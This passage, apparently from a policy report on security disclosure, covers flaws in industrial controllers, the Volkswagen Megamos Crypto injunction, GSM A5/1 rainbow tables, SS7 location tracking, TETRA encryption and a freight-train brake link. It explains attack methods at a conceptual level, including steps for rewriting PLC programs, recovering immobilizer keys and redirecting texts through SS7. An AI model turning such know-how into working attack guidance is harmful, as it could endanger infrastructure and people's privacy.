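In June 2022, Forescout published a similar study of operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. It named the study OT:ICEFALL, after the stage that follows base camp on the climb up Everest. Forescout described 56 flaws in products from ten makers, and a year later its *OT:ICEFALL* gave a final count of 61 flaws and 13 makers. Unlike Basecamp's researchers, Forescout went through CISA's disclosure process, and CISA issued advisories with protective steps for many of the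 products.

Forescout found that 38% of the original flaws let an attacker obtain passwords or other login details, and 21% let an attacker alter firmware. None of the systems it examined could check a digital signature on a new control program. Peterson had suggested an industry security certificate as one way to recognize a safe controller, but 74% of the affected product families had a certificate of some kind.

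Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of security research, told SecurityWeek in *From Basecamp to Icefall* that not much had changed in ten years. The study supports this for the industry in general. It is weaker evidence about the companies that Basecamp tested, because most of the products Forescout named came from other companies. Forescout also sells network monitoring, one of the protections it recommended.

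Forescout wanted every flaw to have a CVE number so that owners would know what was wrong with their equipment and could press makers to fix it. Ron Fabela, of the industrial security company SynSaber, disagreed. A new number can force a power or pipeline company to check whether it owns the product, hold an internal review, answer to CISA and write a plan. Fabela told The Register, in *What to do about inherent security flaws in critical infrastructure?*, that Modbus alone could produce thousands of numbers for products that owners could do nothing about. In Tech Newsday's *Many OT products are ‘insecure by design,’ say researchers* (2022), he said safer versions of industrial protocols existed but companies had been slow to adopt them.

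Fabela's objection is strongest when a CVE number leads only to paperwork. But owners can usually do something about a flaw, even if that is only moving the controller to a separate network, and buyers can choose another product. The WPSplinter case, in which router makers had no CVE number to track, suggests that leaving a flaw unnumbered can also cause problems. CISA could reduce the paperwork by issuing one record for each insecure protocol, listing the products that use it.

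SynSaber also found that makers had offered no patch or other remedy for 13% of the flaws in CISA's industrial advisories in the first half of 2022, and 34% in the first half of 2023. The increase does not necessarily mean that products got worse, because the share would also rise if researchers obtained more CVE numbers for weaknesses that makers designed in.

### Whether attackers used Basecamp's tools

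In October 2012, DHS warned that politically motivated hackers were using search engines to find control systems and had access to a growing collection of exploit tools. Some had posted device addresses and invited others to visit them. This shows that they were interested in control systems, but not that anyone had run a Basecamp module against a working plant.

The best-known attacks since then have used the same kind of weakness, though none of the published accounts seems to involve Basecamp's tools.

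| Target | Year | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid in Kyiv, Ukraine | 2016 | Sent standard commands that opened circuit breakers |
| Petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia | 2017 | Loaded their own code into safety controllers through the maker's programming protocol |
| Unitronics controllers at US water utilities and elsewhere | 2023 | Replaced the control programs on devices that often still had the default password |
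| District heating in Lviv, Ukraine | 2024 | Sent Modbus commands that disrupted the heating of about 600 apartment buildings |

Attackers could have used Basecamp's tools without anyone finding out. Wightman noted that many of the controllers did not record the attacks his team had discovered. Hemsley and Fisher wrote in *History of Cyber Incidents and Threats to Industrial Control Systems* that most incidents never become public. Still, in 2022 Wightman saw no sign of widespread abuse of these weaknesses, although in 2012 he had expected misuse.

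The tools may have added little to what attackers could already do, because anyone who could reach a controller could often use the maker's own software. A skilled team could also work out the simplest protocols quickly, as Forescout did. The main risk came from unskilled people, few of whom seem to have wanted to attack a factory. As far as anyone can tell, publishing the tools did less harm than ICS-CERT feared and much less good than Peterson hoped.

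### The attacks of 2026

In 2026, attackers used ordinary engineering software against American waterworks, energy companies and local governments. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other agencies, blames a group linked to Iran. It describes disruptions since at least March:

1. The attackers rented servers abroad and ran the makers' programming software on them.
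2. They connected to Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens controllers that anyone could reach over the internet.
3. They copied the project files, which contain the control programs.
4. They changed or deleted parts of the programs and altered the readings on operators' screens.

Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. At one site, the attackers left the normal program running but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

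This is close to what Wightman had feared. He had thought that attackers' main obstacle would be their ignorance of each plant, and the project files gave them some of the information they lacked. It also took longer than the five or ten years he had suggested. Peterson's three-year replacement program would have ended by 2015.

The group had prepared for 18 months, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which summarizes research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Siemens found no previously unknown flaw in its products and blamed the way owners had connected and configured them. No CVE number applied, so an owner who checked only numbered flaws would have found no warning. Some newer controllers can authenticate commands, but this protects a plant only if someone turns the feature on.

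Wightman told The Register that even with authentication, an attacker who takes over an engineer's computer could send harmful programs from it, and that encryption would make them harder to spot. His remedy was to throw away every controller the computer could reach, which he doubted many owners would do.

CISA said that attackers had targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026. TechRadar reports in *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* that some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or run equipment by hand, and that it was not certain who was responsible. Two water systems in Georgia disclosed breaches that summer. Kann and Yamanouchi (2026) report in *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* that parts of Clayton County temporarily lost water, and that officials were investigating a cyberattack as a possible cause.

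Too many controllers are still online. TechRadar's *Unforgivable Exposure* reports that the security company Bitsight counted 180,000 exposed industrial devices in 2024, up from 160,000 after years of improvement, and expected more than 200,000 by the end of 2025. These figures cannot show whether exposure has fallen since Radvanovsky's 2012 list of half a million, because the two projects may have counted different kinds of device. Bitsight's Pedro Umbelino attributed much of the exposure to convenience, since installers want to finish quickly and operators like to connect from home.

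An owner can take a controller off the internet without a patch or the maker's permission. On Rockwell controllers, the agencies also recommend turning a physical switch to the "run" position, which prevents anyone from changing the program over the network. Changing the program then requires a visit to the controller, which is inconvenient for an engineer if the controller is at a remote pumping station, but much harder for an attacker in another country.

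## When a manufacturer asks a court to stop publication: Volkswagen and Megamos Crypto

Project Basecamp's researchers released their tools without telling the makers first. Three academics who found flaws in a common car-key chip gave its maker nine months' notice, but Volkswagen still persuaded an English court to stop them from publishing. When their paper came out two years late, the worst flaw was still in the cars.

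### How a key proves itself to a car

An immobilizer stops thieves from hot-wiring a car. A chip in the plastic head of the key has to identify itself by radio before the engine will start. If it doesn't, the car's computer blocks the fuel injection and the ignition.

Megamos Crypto is one such chip, made by the Swiss company EM Microelectronic. Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo used it in many models. Each chip shares a 96-bit secret key with its car. Verdult and Garcia (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, describe how the two recognize each other:

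1. The car reads the chip's identification number.
2. The car picks a random number, uses the secret key to compute a code from it, and sends both to the chip.
3. The chip does the same calculation. If it gets the same code, it replies with a second code, which also depends on the random number.
4. The car checks the second code and lets the engine start.

The secret key never travels over the air, and the codes change each time. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege still found three ways to recover the secret key and imitate the owner's car key.

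The most serious weakness is in the cipher, the formula that produces the codes. The secret key has 96 bits, but the cipher's internal state has only 56, and an attacker can run the cipher backwards. An attacker who records two exchanges between the car and its key can therefore search 2^56 possibilities instead of 2^96, about a trillion times fewer. A specialized parallel computer could finish the search within two days.

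The other two attacks exploit careless setup. The chip stores its secret key in six blocks of 16 bits, and a programming device can overwrite one block at a time. Many chips had no lock against this, or only a publicly known default PIN. An attacker could overwrite a block and then work out its old value, since 16 bits allow only 65,536 values. The team started several cars this way. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* reports that the whole attack took 30 minutes.

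Some carmakers had also chosen weak secret keys. Many of these keys began with 32 zero bits, and a laptop with a 1.5-terabyte table prepared in advance could recover such a key in a few minutes. One German car's key seemed to contain only 24 bits of randomness, which allows about 17 million possibilities.

All three attacks require the thief to get close to both the car and its key. A parking attendant has access to both, and two thieves could also work together, one near the car and the other near the owner carrying the key.

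### What an update could not change

EM had built the cipher into the chip, and Verdult and Garcia concluded that only a complete redesign would remove its weaknesses. Carmakers could not deliver such a change through a software update. Every affected car would have had to go to a garage for new keys and a compatible immobilizer. Better chips with a standard cipher were already on the market and cost at most a dollar more, but they helped only people buying new cars.

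The setup mistakes were easier to correct. Carmakers could choose random secret keys and lock the chips' memory. Owners could lock a chip themselves with a radio reader and the team's free software, though few would have known how.

### From notice to publication

The French company Thales designed the cipher in the 1990s and licensed it to the chip maker EM, according to Communications of the ACM (2013). EM sold chips to Delphi, a parts supplier, which sold complete immobilizers to Volkswagen and other carmakers.

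| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | The researchers tell EM about the flaws |
| February 2013 | Garcia moves from the Netherlands to the University of Birmingham in England |
| May 23, 2013 | Volkswagen learns of the planned paper |
| June 25, 2013 | The High Court in London grants an interim injunction |
| August 2013 | Verdult speaks at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington without describing the flaw in the cipher |
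| August 2015 | The paper appears with one sentence removed |

The researchers offered EM their help and heard little back. EM had nine months before publication, longer than the six months researchers customarily allowed for hardware, but Volkswagen had less than three. Volkswagen first obtained an emergency order without notice to the researchers, then asked for an injunction to last until a trial. Garcia's move probably mattered a great deal, because the other two researchers lived in the Netherlands and the publisher was American.

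According to King and Henderson's *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*, the injunction also covered the researchers' universities and anyone who helped them publish the disputed sections. The researchers withdrew the paper but published its hash, which revealed none of the text but would let them prove later what they had written in 2013. Removing even one sentence changes the hash, so it can verify only the original file, not the version published in 2015.

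### Whether the cipher was a confidential secret

Volkswagen needed a legal right that publication would infringe, because showing that the paper was dangerous was not enough to stop it. The company relied on the law of confidential information. As Bird & Bird's *Confidential information* summarizes the English rules, the information must not be public, the recipient must have had a duty to keep it confidential, and the recipient must have broken that duty to the owner's detriment.

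The researchers worked out the cipher, which none of the companies had given them, by analyzing the software for Tango Programmer, a €1,000 product from the Bulgarian company Scorpio. Locksmiths and garages can use Tango Programmer to make car keys, so its software had to contain the cipher.

English law allows people to take apart a product they have bought to see how it works. In *Mars v Teknowledge* (1999), a judge held that this applies even if the maker has encrypted the information. If Scorpio had worked out the cipher by cutting open a chip and studying its circuits under a microscope, it would have obtained the cipher legitimately. If someone had leaked the cipher to Scorpio, a buyer of Scorpio's software who knew or should have known about the leak could have a duty to keep the cipher secret.

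Mr Justice Birss did not know which had happened. According to motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), he refused to assume the worst just because the software came from Bulgaria or its website was in broken English. But he found its origins "murky" and thought the researchers had made too little effort to check them. He had added Thales to the case as the probable owner of the secret, and he concluded that Thales and Volkswagen would probably win on this point at trial.

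The lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson, whose critique barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length, were puzzled by how readily the judge inferred wrongdoing by Scorpio. They also pointed out that the researchers, or anyone else, could have paid about €50,000 to have the chip analyzed and then published the cipher without permission. Secrecy therefore gave the cipher's owner limited protection, even if the cipher was still a secret in law.

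### How the judge weighed car theft

The researchers argued that the public had a right to know about the weakness and that their freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protected the paper. They said the cipher was no longer secret, since anyone could buy Tango Programmer. They considered the risk of theft unrealistic because a thief would need a car, its key and two days of computing.

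English law sets a higher bar for interim injunctions in cases about free expression than in other cases. The court must normally be satisfied that the claimant will probably succeed at trial, and should otherwise be "exceedingly slow" to stop publication. Birss thought the companies had met this test. According to Rihanna tops' *Secrets on wheels* (2013), a copy of a summary by the legal blog IPKat, he accepted that people could exaggerate the risk of theft. But the paper would make public a new way of stealing cars, and he saw no reason why organized gangs would not use it. He weighed academic freedom against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

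The judge, Birss, was also influenced by what the researchers could still publish. ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car* reports that Volkswagen had asked for a version without the cipher and the researchers had declined. They said reviewers would have to assess a shortened paper again, so it would miss the conference. Birss allowed all but one of the cuts the companies wanted. The researchers could still announce that they had worked out the cipher and that an attack existed.

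A passage from the judgment, which a reader posted under Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013), shows how much the researchers had annoyed Birss by refusing one request. At a meeting in June, EM and Delphi had asked them to remove a single item, Definition 3.8. Birss called responsible disclosure, the older name for coordinated disclosure, the researchers' "mantra" and a justification for what they had already decided to do.

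Carolina and Paterson replied that he had overlooked the purpose of a fixed deadline, which is to stop companies from stalling. This is a good defense of deadlines in general, but it is weaker here because no patch was coming, so another few months of delay could not have deprived owners of one. Those months also could not have given Volkswagen enough time to replace the chips in millions of cars.

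Birss made the interim order after a hurried hearing, without the evidence that a trial would have produced. He decided only that the companies would probably win. The two sides later agreed on publication, so the court never finally decided whether Scorpio had obtained the cipher lawfully or whether the researchers had done anything wrong.

### The Dutch ruling on Mifare Classic

Five years earlier, a Dutch court had refused a similar request. The Dutch company NXP sold the Mifare Classic, a contactless chip used in building passes and transport cards, including London's Oyster card. In March 2008, researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen, including Garcia, warned that the chip's security was seriously flawed. They planned to publish the details at a conference in October, and NXP sued to stop them.

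On July 18, the court in Arnhem ruled for the university, also in preliminary proceedings. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* summarizes the reasoning. Article 10 allows restrictions only for a pressing social need, and NXP had to show convincingly that one existed. The researchers had acted with care, and the public had an interest in knowing about the flaws so that people could take precautions. Any damage would come from NXP's decision to sell a deficient chip, not from the paper.

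The possible harm does not explain the different outcomes very well. NXP also warned that criminals would use the paper, and said that some customers would need years to replace their systems. According to Computable, NXP's chip controlled access to government buildings, so the risk went well beyond fare evasion.

The source of the cipher is a better explanation. The Radboud researchers had studied the Mifare cards and readers, whereas the Megamos team had relied on someone else's software and could not say where its contents came from. The researchers' willingness to compromise may have mattered too. Radboud had offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, and NXP had refused. In the English case, the researchers turned down a compromise.

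The judges also disagreed about who would be responsible for the harm. The Dutch court blamed NXP, which made the chip, while Birss mainly considered what thieves would do with the paper. Communications of the ACM doubted that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands. Volkswagen would probably have lost if a Dutch judge had followed the Mifare ruling, although the software's murky origin would have given it an argument that NXP did not have.

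### What two years of secrecy achieved

Thieves may already have had other ways to start these cars. Dutch police had told the researchers of unexplained thefts, and they suspected devices sold to diagnose car faults. But Verdult and Garcia found that none of the locksmith tools they knew of, including Tango Programmer, could recover a chip's secret key. The paper would therefore have given many thieves something new, as Birss feared.

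A thief also needs to know the cipher to carry out the two faster attacks, which were not in dispute in court, so keeping it secret hindered those as well as the two-day attack. A capable gang could have extracted it from Tango Programmer, as the academics had, but that took skill and probably months of work.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that the injunction would not stop criminals and would keep everyone else from understanding the problem. Motorlaw replied that Volkswagen and Thales understood the problem and could fix it, but the companies could fix only part of it. Verdult and Garcia wrote in December 2015 that, to their understanding, there were now measures against the two setup mistakes. They did not say whether anyone had applied these measures to cars already on the road, and they still considered the attack on the cipher hard to prevent.

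Not all the carmakers had stopped using the chip, either. The team's test cars included a 2014 Seat Ibiza, from one of Volkswagen's own brands. This does not prove that Volkswagen ignored the warning, because car designs take years to change. But some people bought a vulnerable car while the injunction kept the details from them. Volkswagen could have helped those buyers by publishing a list of affected models, without revealing the cipher.

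It would be hard to tie later thefts to the paper. An imitated car key leaves no broken lock, and police already had unexplained thefts before 2013. Even a rise in thefts after August 2015 could have come from other electronic methods. The evidence is too weak to show that the injunction prevented thefts or that lifting it caused any.

The case may also have discouraged other research. Carolina and Paterson feared that foreign academics would avoid British co-authors. Ed Felten of Princeton, who wrote the university's post, recalled withdrawing a 2001 paper on music copy protection after the recording industry threatened to sue. *Above the Parapets* describes a 2026 interview study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas as the first qualitative study of how researchers experience legal risk. Interviews can show why researchers drop a project, but not how many flaws go unreported as a result.

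### Notice, sources and one sentence

The researchers' clearest mistake was relying on EM to warn Volkswagen. Birss accepted that Volkswagen's late discovery was not their fault, but he still granted the injunction. Anyone who finds a flaw in a component should also write to the companies that sell the finished product and give each of them the planned publication date. If the researchers had told Volkswagen in November 2012, it might still have sued, but the dispute could have taken place that winter instead of a few weeks before the conference.

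Researchers should also establish where their information comes from before they base a paper on it. Having the chip analyzed would have cost 50 times as much as Tango Programmer, a large sum for a university group, but it would have removed most of Volkswagen's claim. A cheaper precaution would have been to ask Scorpio how it had obtained the cipher and keep a record of the answer, or to ask a university lawyer whether the software was safe to use.

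*Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (The Truth About Cars, 2015) reports that the sentence the researchers finally removed described one component of the chip's calculations. The rest of the 16-page paper appeared. It is unclear whether the researchers could have had the same deal in June 2013 by giving up Definition 3.8. That may not be the passage they later removed, and Volkswagen might not have accepted so small a cut at the time. Felten doubted that the passage was minor, since removing it could hardly prevent thefts unless it contained important information.

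Authors can prepare for this kind of dispute by writing a second version of the paper that omits the step an attacker would most need, and asking the conference to review both. The Megamos team could then have presented an approved paper in August 2013 and argued about the omitted step later.

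## Getting an industry to replace a shared protocol: GSM encryption and SS7

Volkswagen could have put a better chip in its next model without consulting other carmakers. A telephone company has less freedom to change a protocol, because its network has to use the same protocols as all its customers' phones and the networks of hundreds of other companies.

### Why an old cipher survives

GSM, the second generation (2G) of mobile phone networks, encrypts calls between the phone and the nearest base station. Its main cipher, A5/1, dates from the late 1980s. When a phone connects, it lists the ciphers it supports and the network picks one. An operator that switched off A5/1 would leave some older phones without encryption or service. A phone maker that left it out would cause the same problem for customers in countries where operators used only A5/1. So operators and phone makers keep supporting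 A5/1 for years after a better cipher is ready.

The better cipher does not fully protect the people who have it, because GSM can use the same key with any of its ciphers. In 2003, Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed how to exploit this. An attacker records a well-encrypted call, then poses as a base station and makes the phone reuse the key with a weak cipher. Breaking the weak cipher reveals the key, which also decrypts the recording. Phones remain vulnerable to this attack until they refuse the weak cipher.

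The industry has managed that once, with A5/2, a deliberately weaker cipher for export that the three researchers could break in under a second. From July 2006, the GSM Association, which represents operators, barred new phones from supporting A5/2. Operators that still used it could switch to A5/1, which every phone already had, but there was no substitute for A5/1 that every phone had.

### Two terabytes of tables

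A5/1 turns a 64-bit key into a stream of bits called the keystream, which the phone combines with the digitized call. Anyone who knows what an encrypted message contains can recover the keystream from it. GSM sends many predictable control messages, which makes this easy.

The attacker then has to find which internal state of the cipher produced that keystream. There are 2^64 possible states, too many to try for each call. A table listing every state beside its output would fill about 300 million terabytes. Precomputed tables offer a compromise between time and storage:

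1. Start from any state and run the cipher to get 64 bits of output.
2. Treat the output as a new state and run the cipher again. Repeat this about a million times to make a chain.
3. Store only the first and last values of the chain, and build many more chains the same way.
4. To attack a call, start from the recorded keystream and repeat the process until it reaches a stored last value.
5. Recompute that chain from its first value. The value just before the recorded keystream is the state, from which the attacker can work back to the key.

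Each chain covers a million values but takes up the space of two, though the attacker has to redo some of the calculation for every call. Chains that run into each other waste space, so "rainbow tables" vary the rule slightly along the chain. A weakness in A5/1 also reduces the work, because only 16% of the cipher's states remain possible after its warm-up steps (Stevenson, 2010, *GSM eavesdropping*). According to the Linux news site LWN, the final set of 380 tables took up 2 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

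Cryptographers had known for years that A5/1 was weak. *Subverting the security base of GSM* (Nohl and Krißler, 2009) dates the first public evidence to 1994, lists academic attacks from 1997, 2000, 2003 and 2005, and says that tools to break the cipher were widespread among intelligence agencies. *Breaking GSM with rainbow Tables* (Meyer, 2011) recounts that two engineers announced in 2008 that they could break A5/1 in 30 seconds with tables and $200,000 of hardware. Nobody released the tables computed that year.

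Karsten Nohl and Chris Paget therefore organized volunteers to compute a new set of tables and share it freely. On December 27, 2009, Nohl told a conference in Berlin that the tables were ready. eWeek's *Mobile Phone Encryption Crack Downplayed by GSMA* quotes him as saying, "We are trying to push operators to adopt better security measures."

Before GSM Association officials had seen the research, a spokeswoman played it down, writing that "reports of an imminent GSM eavesdropping capability are common", according to *GSM crypto cracked*. The association was right, as Nohl and Paget conceded, that the tables alone could not intercept a call. A listener also needed a radio receiver that could follow the call as it hopped between frequencies. But this requirement gave operators little extra time. By August 2010, Nohl had presented a program called Kraken that was said to find the key within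 seconds.

*Breaking GSM privacy* (Nohl, 2010) also suggested that operators fill the unused space in short messages with random bytes. GSM fills this space with a fixed value, which gives attackers known text. Each random byte would make the attack about a hundred times harder, according to Nohl. Phones ignore the filler, so an operator could change the messages its own equipment sent without replacing any phones.

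### A5/3 and the end of 2G

The industry had specified a stronger cipher, A5/3, in 2002. Deutsche Telekom announced in December 2013 that it was introducing A5/3 across its German 2G network. The announcement came four years after Nohl's talk but only weeks after reports that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which suggests that the spying scandal influenced the company more than the tables did. Its network still accepted A5/1 from older phones that could not handle A5/3.

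Most users will get rid of A5/1 only when their operator closes its 2G network, which operators do mainly to reuse the radio frequencies for 4G and 5G. *Global mobile operators accelerate 2G & 3G switch-offs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 139 operators in 70 markets had closed 2G or planned to by June 2026. Many of these closures are still plans. In an earlier count, reported in TelecomLead's *GSA forecast on shutdown of 2G and 3G mobile networks*, only 51 of 131 such operators had finished.

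Old machines are now a bigger obstacle to closing 2G networks than old phones. TelecomLead's *Europe Leads Global 2G and 3G Network Switch-off* reports that Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands closed their newer 3G networks first and kept some 2G coverage for connected equipment. British operators have until 2033 to close their 2G networks. The Connexion's *Old phones may be impacted as France begins 2G network shutdown* (2026) reports that Orange switched off 2G at its first 61 sites, around Biarritz, on March 31, 2026, and plans to finish by the end of the year. Arcep, the French regulator, still counted two million SIM cards in devices that can use only 2G, according to its *2G and 3G mobile network sunsets* (2026). Some of these devices are in lifts, where a failed connection could leave an emergency call unanswered.

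Shutting down a 2G network does not stop a phone from connecting to a fake 2G base station. Since 2021, owners of many Android phones have been able to turn off 2G without waiting for anyone else, though they may lose service where nothing newer is available.

### How SS7 trusts every network

Encrypting a call between the phone and the base station does not protect it if another telephone company can ask for the call. Telephone companies use Signalling System 7 (SS7) to set up calls, deliver texts and keep track of phones that are roaming. They standardized it in the 1980s, when there were few of them and most were state-controlled or very large. Engel's *SS7* explains that they built in no authentication because they trusted one another.

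Many more companies now have access. Each piece of equipment on the network has an address called a Global Title, and some operators lease these addresses to other businesses. An attacker with access can do the following:

1. Ask the target's home network where to deliver a text to the target's number. The reply identifies the subscriber and the switch that is serving the phone.
2. Ask that switch which base station the phone is using, which gives its approximate location.
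3. Tell the home network that the phone has just connected to the attacker's equipment. The home network then sends the target's texts there.

Networks need all three kinds of message to serve people who travel, so an operator cannot simply block them.

Tobias Engel warned in Berlin in 2008 that anyone with access to SS7 could work out which city a phone was in (*Locating Mobile Phones using SS7*). Six years later, he presented a more precise method, accurate to 50 meters at best, according to the Chaos Communication Congress summary of his talk, *SS7*. Threatpost reported that he showed a volunteer's journey from Seattle to the Netherlands and on to Hamburg.

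Nohl had found similar weaknesses independently, and showed that someone who had recorded an encrypted call could ask the network for its key through SS7. This works against A5/3 as easily as against A5/1. Many governments knew about SS7's weaknesses before the talks made them public. Dozens of countries had already bought systems that tracked people through SS7, according to *German researchers discover a flaw that could let anyone listen* (2014).

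### The German bank thefts, and filters

In May 2017, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that thieves had used SS7 to empty German bank accounts. They tricked customers into revealing their banking passwords, then redirected the text messages carrying the banks' one-time codes and used the codes to approve transfers. The operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that the January attack had come through a foreign network, which it blocked.

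The thefts came more than two years after the 2014 talks and eight years after Engel's first talk. The banks could have protected their customers without any change to SS7 by sending the codes through an app. But text messages were cheap and worked on any phone, and the weakness was in a system the banks did not run.

Operators can also protect their own customers by filtering requests from other networks. A filter discards those that only the operator's own equipment should send. It can also check that a request about a visiting customer comes from that customer's home network, and reject a message that places a phone in Africa ten minutes after it was last seen in Berlin. Unlike a new cipher, a filter helps even if no other operator installs one, but customers who travel also depend on the filters of the networks they visit.

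Attackers have adapted to operators' filters. In July 2025, the security company Enea described a surveillance company that hid the target's identity from some filters by encoding its location requests in an unusual way. *Bad Connection* (2026), from Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, used operators' filtering logs to identify two more tracking campaigns. In one, the attackers sent location requests through SS7 and its 4G successor, Diameter. In the other, they sent texts with hidden commands that made the SIM card report the phone's location, according to The Record's *Surveillance companies exploiting telecom systems to track location*. CyberInsider reports that one of the campaigns involved more than 15,000 tracking attempts since 2022, though some of the logged attempts may have failed.

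The attackers used addresses or equipment linked to operators in 16 countries and Jersey, so blocking one foreign network would not have kept them out. Diameter, a newer protocol than SS7, has security features, but many operators do not enforce them. Replacing SS7 therefore achieves little if operators still trust whoever is connected. According to CyberScoop, the Citizen Lab researchers wrote that the abuse continues "unabated and without consequence".

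*Global Titles and Mobile Network Security*, published by the British regulator Ofcom, concluded that the industry's code of conduct and the technical controls of some companies that lease out Global Titles had not prevented abuse. On April 22, 2025, Ofcom banned new leases immediately and gave existing customers a year to make other arrangements. ISPreview reports that two groups of users had until October 22, 2026.

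The ban makes it harder to attack phones from British addresses, but an attacker can still lease an address in another country. Citizen Lab's list includes the United Kingdom, but the campaigns began years before the ban took full effect, so this does not show that the ban failed. Ofcom can enforce the ban through its control of British telephone numbers, without waiting for the rest of the world to agree on a new protocol.

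### TETRA: a remedy with the same weakness

Police forces, power companies and railways in more than 100 countries use a radio standard called TETRA. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the standard in 1995 but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the algorithms from a radio and found five flaws, which they described in *TETRA:BURST*.

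The simplest flaw was a deliberate reduction of the key in TEA1, the algorithm for commercial users and some foreign police forces. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits, leaving about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can try in under a minute. ETSI (2023) denied that this was a backdoor and said export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the group responsible for TETRA, thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier (Zetter, *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). Midnight Blue replied by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998.

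The researchers first contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021. The centre's guidelines suggest keeping hardware vulnerabilities secret for six months, but the researchers waited until July 24, 2023, to tell the public and until August 9 to give the technical details. The extra time let the centre send a detailed warning to police forces, manufacturers and other governments' response teams. ETSI had begun revising the standard before it heard from the researchers, and it released the new version in October 2022. Manufacturers had patches for some of the flaws by the time of publication.

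Midnight Blue published its version of the secret algorithms but withheld its attack code. This probably delayed few capable attackers, since a search of 32-bit keys is easy to write once the algorithm is public. During the long embargo, some owners went unwarned because they could not be identified or reached privately. A power company among them would have gone on trusting TEA1 for a year and a half longer than necessary.

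No patch could strengthen TEA1 without making old and new radios incompatible. ETSI instead advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message from one radio to the other. In August 2025, Midnight Blue announced that it had found a version of one such product, made by Sepura, that cut its 128-bit key to 56 bits. *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* (Zetter, 2025) reports ETSI's reply that an industry association had designed the extra encryption and that buyers could choose another. Murgatroyd expected government customers to know how strong their encryption was, but Jos Wetzels of Midnight Blue doubted that non-Western governments would knowingly spend millions on 56-bit encryption.

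The 2025 research also found that ETSI's fix for one of the original flaws did not work, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025). Networks that had added the stronger TEA3 while keeping TEA1 for old radios were no safer, because both algorithms used the same network key. An attacker could recover the key through TEA1 and use it against TEA3, much as Barkan and colleagues had proposed 22 years earlier for GSM. To remove the danger, an operator must disable TEA1 completely and then change every key.

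According to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025), only the failed fix was due to get another patch. For the other flaws, users could take measures such as adding ordinary internet encryption to their data. There is no firm evidence that anyone has exploited the flaws, but someone who only listens and decrypts leaves no trace.

Publication did change ETSI's policy on secrecy. In the 2023 interview, Murgatroyd said ETSI was keeping its replacement algorithms secret because governments had strongly recommended it. That November, ETSI decided to publish both the old and the new algorithms, so that outside researchers can look for flaws before police forces have relied on the algorithms for 25 years.

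### The railway brake link

The radio device on the last car of a long American freight train sends information to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes when the driver commands it. The messages carry a checksum, a number calculated from their contents that reveals accidental errors. The checksum does not prove who sent a message, because anyone can calculate a correct one for a forged message. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker with a suitable radio could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

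Neil Smith found the flaw in 2012 while working with ICS-CERT. A committee of the Association of American Railroads maintains the protocol, and Smith says the association wanted proof from a real train rather than a laboratory. Smith could not safely provide that. The association could have arranged a test itself, since one of its subsidiaries ran a railway test center in Colorado.

In 2016, the Boston Review published Smith's broader criticisms of railway security. *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Morris, 2016) reports that the association called the article inaccurate and said hackers had never derailed an American freight train. The association's statement about past attacks did not address whether hackers could derail one. Eric Reuter found the brake flaw independently and presented the technical details at the DEF CON conference in 2018. SecurityWeek's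 *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that Smith later learned somebody had told the association about the flaw as early as 2005.

Smith sent the findings to the government again in 2024, and CISA published its advisory on the flaw, CVE-2025-1727, on July 10, 2025. CISA said replacements were on the way and gave its usual advice to isolate control equipment from other networks, which does nothing against a radio transmitter beside the track. Siemens, one of the makers, said it could offer no countermeasure for its product because the flaw was in the protocol.

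Smith and CISA disagree about how dangerous the flaw is. Smith says an attacker could work from far away with less than $500 of equipment. CISA replied that the attacker would need access to the tracks, specialized equipment and a deep knowledge of the protocol. But Reuter's talk had supplied some of that knowledge seven years earlier, and CISA rated the attack's complexity as low. CISA's stronger argument is that stopping trains across the country would take many people in many places. In 2023, however, attackers stopped about 20 trains in Poland with simple radio commands, although on a different system.

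The association chose a replacement protocol in spring 2025, before the advisory. About 70,000 devices need upgrading, and the protocol's supplier expected the upgrades to begin in 2026, according to GuruFocus's *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol Pioneered by Ondas Networks* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reports that Smith did not expect the new systems before 2027.

### How long replacement takes

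None of the four industries has finished. The table measures time from the first public warning, so it leaves out the years when only the industry knew.

| Protocol | First public warning | Years to December 2026 | Progress | What seems to have moved operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM's A5/1 | 1994 | 32 | Deutsche Telekom adopted A5/3 after 19 years; many 2G networks still run | A spying scandal, then ordinary renewal |
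| SS7 | 2008 | 18 | Filters, and a British ban on leasing addresses | Demonstrations, theft and regulation |
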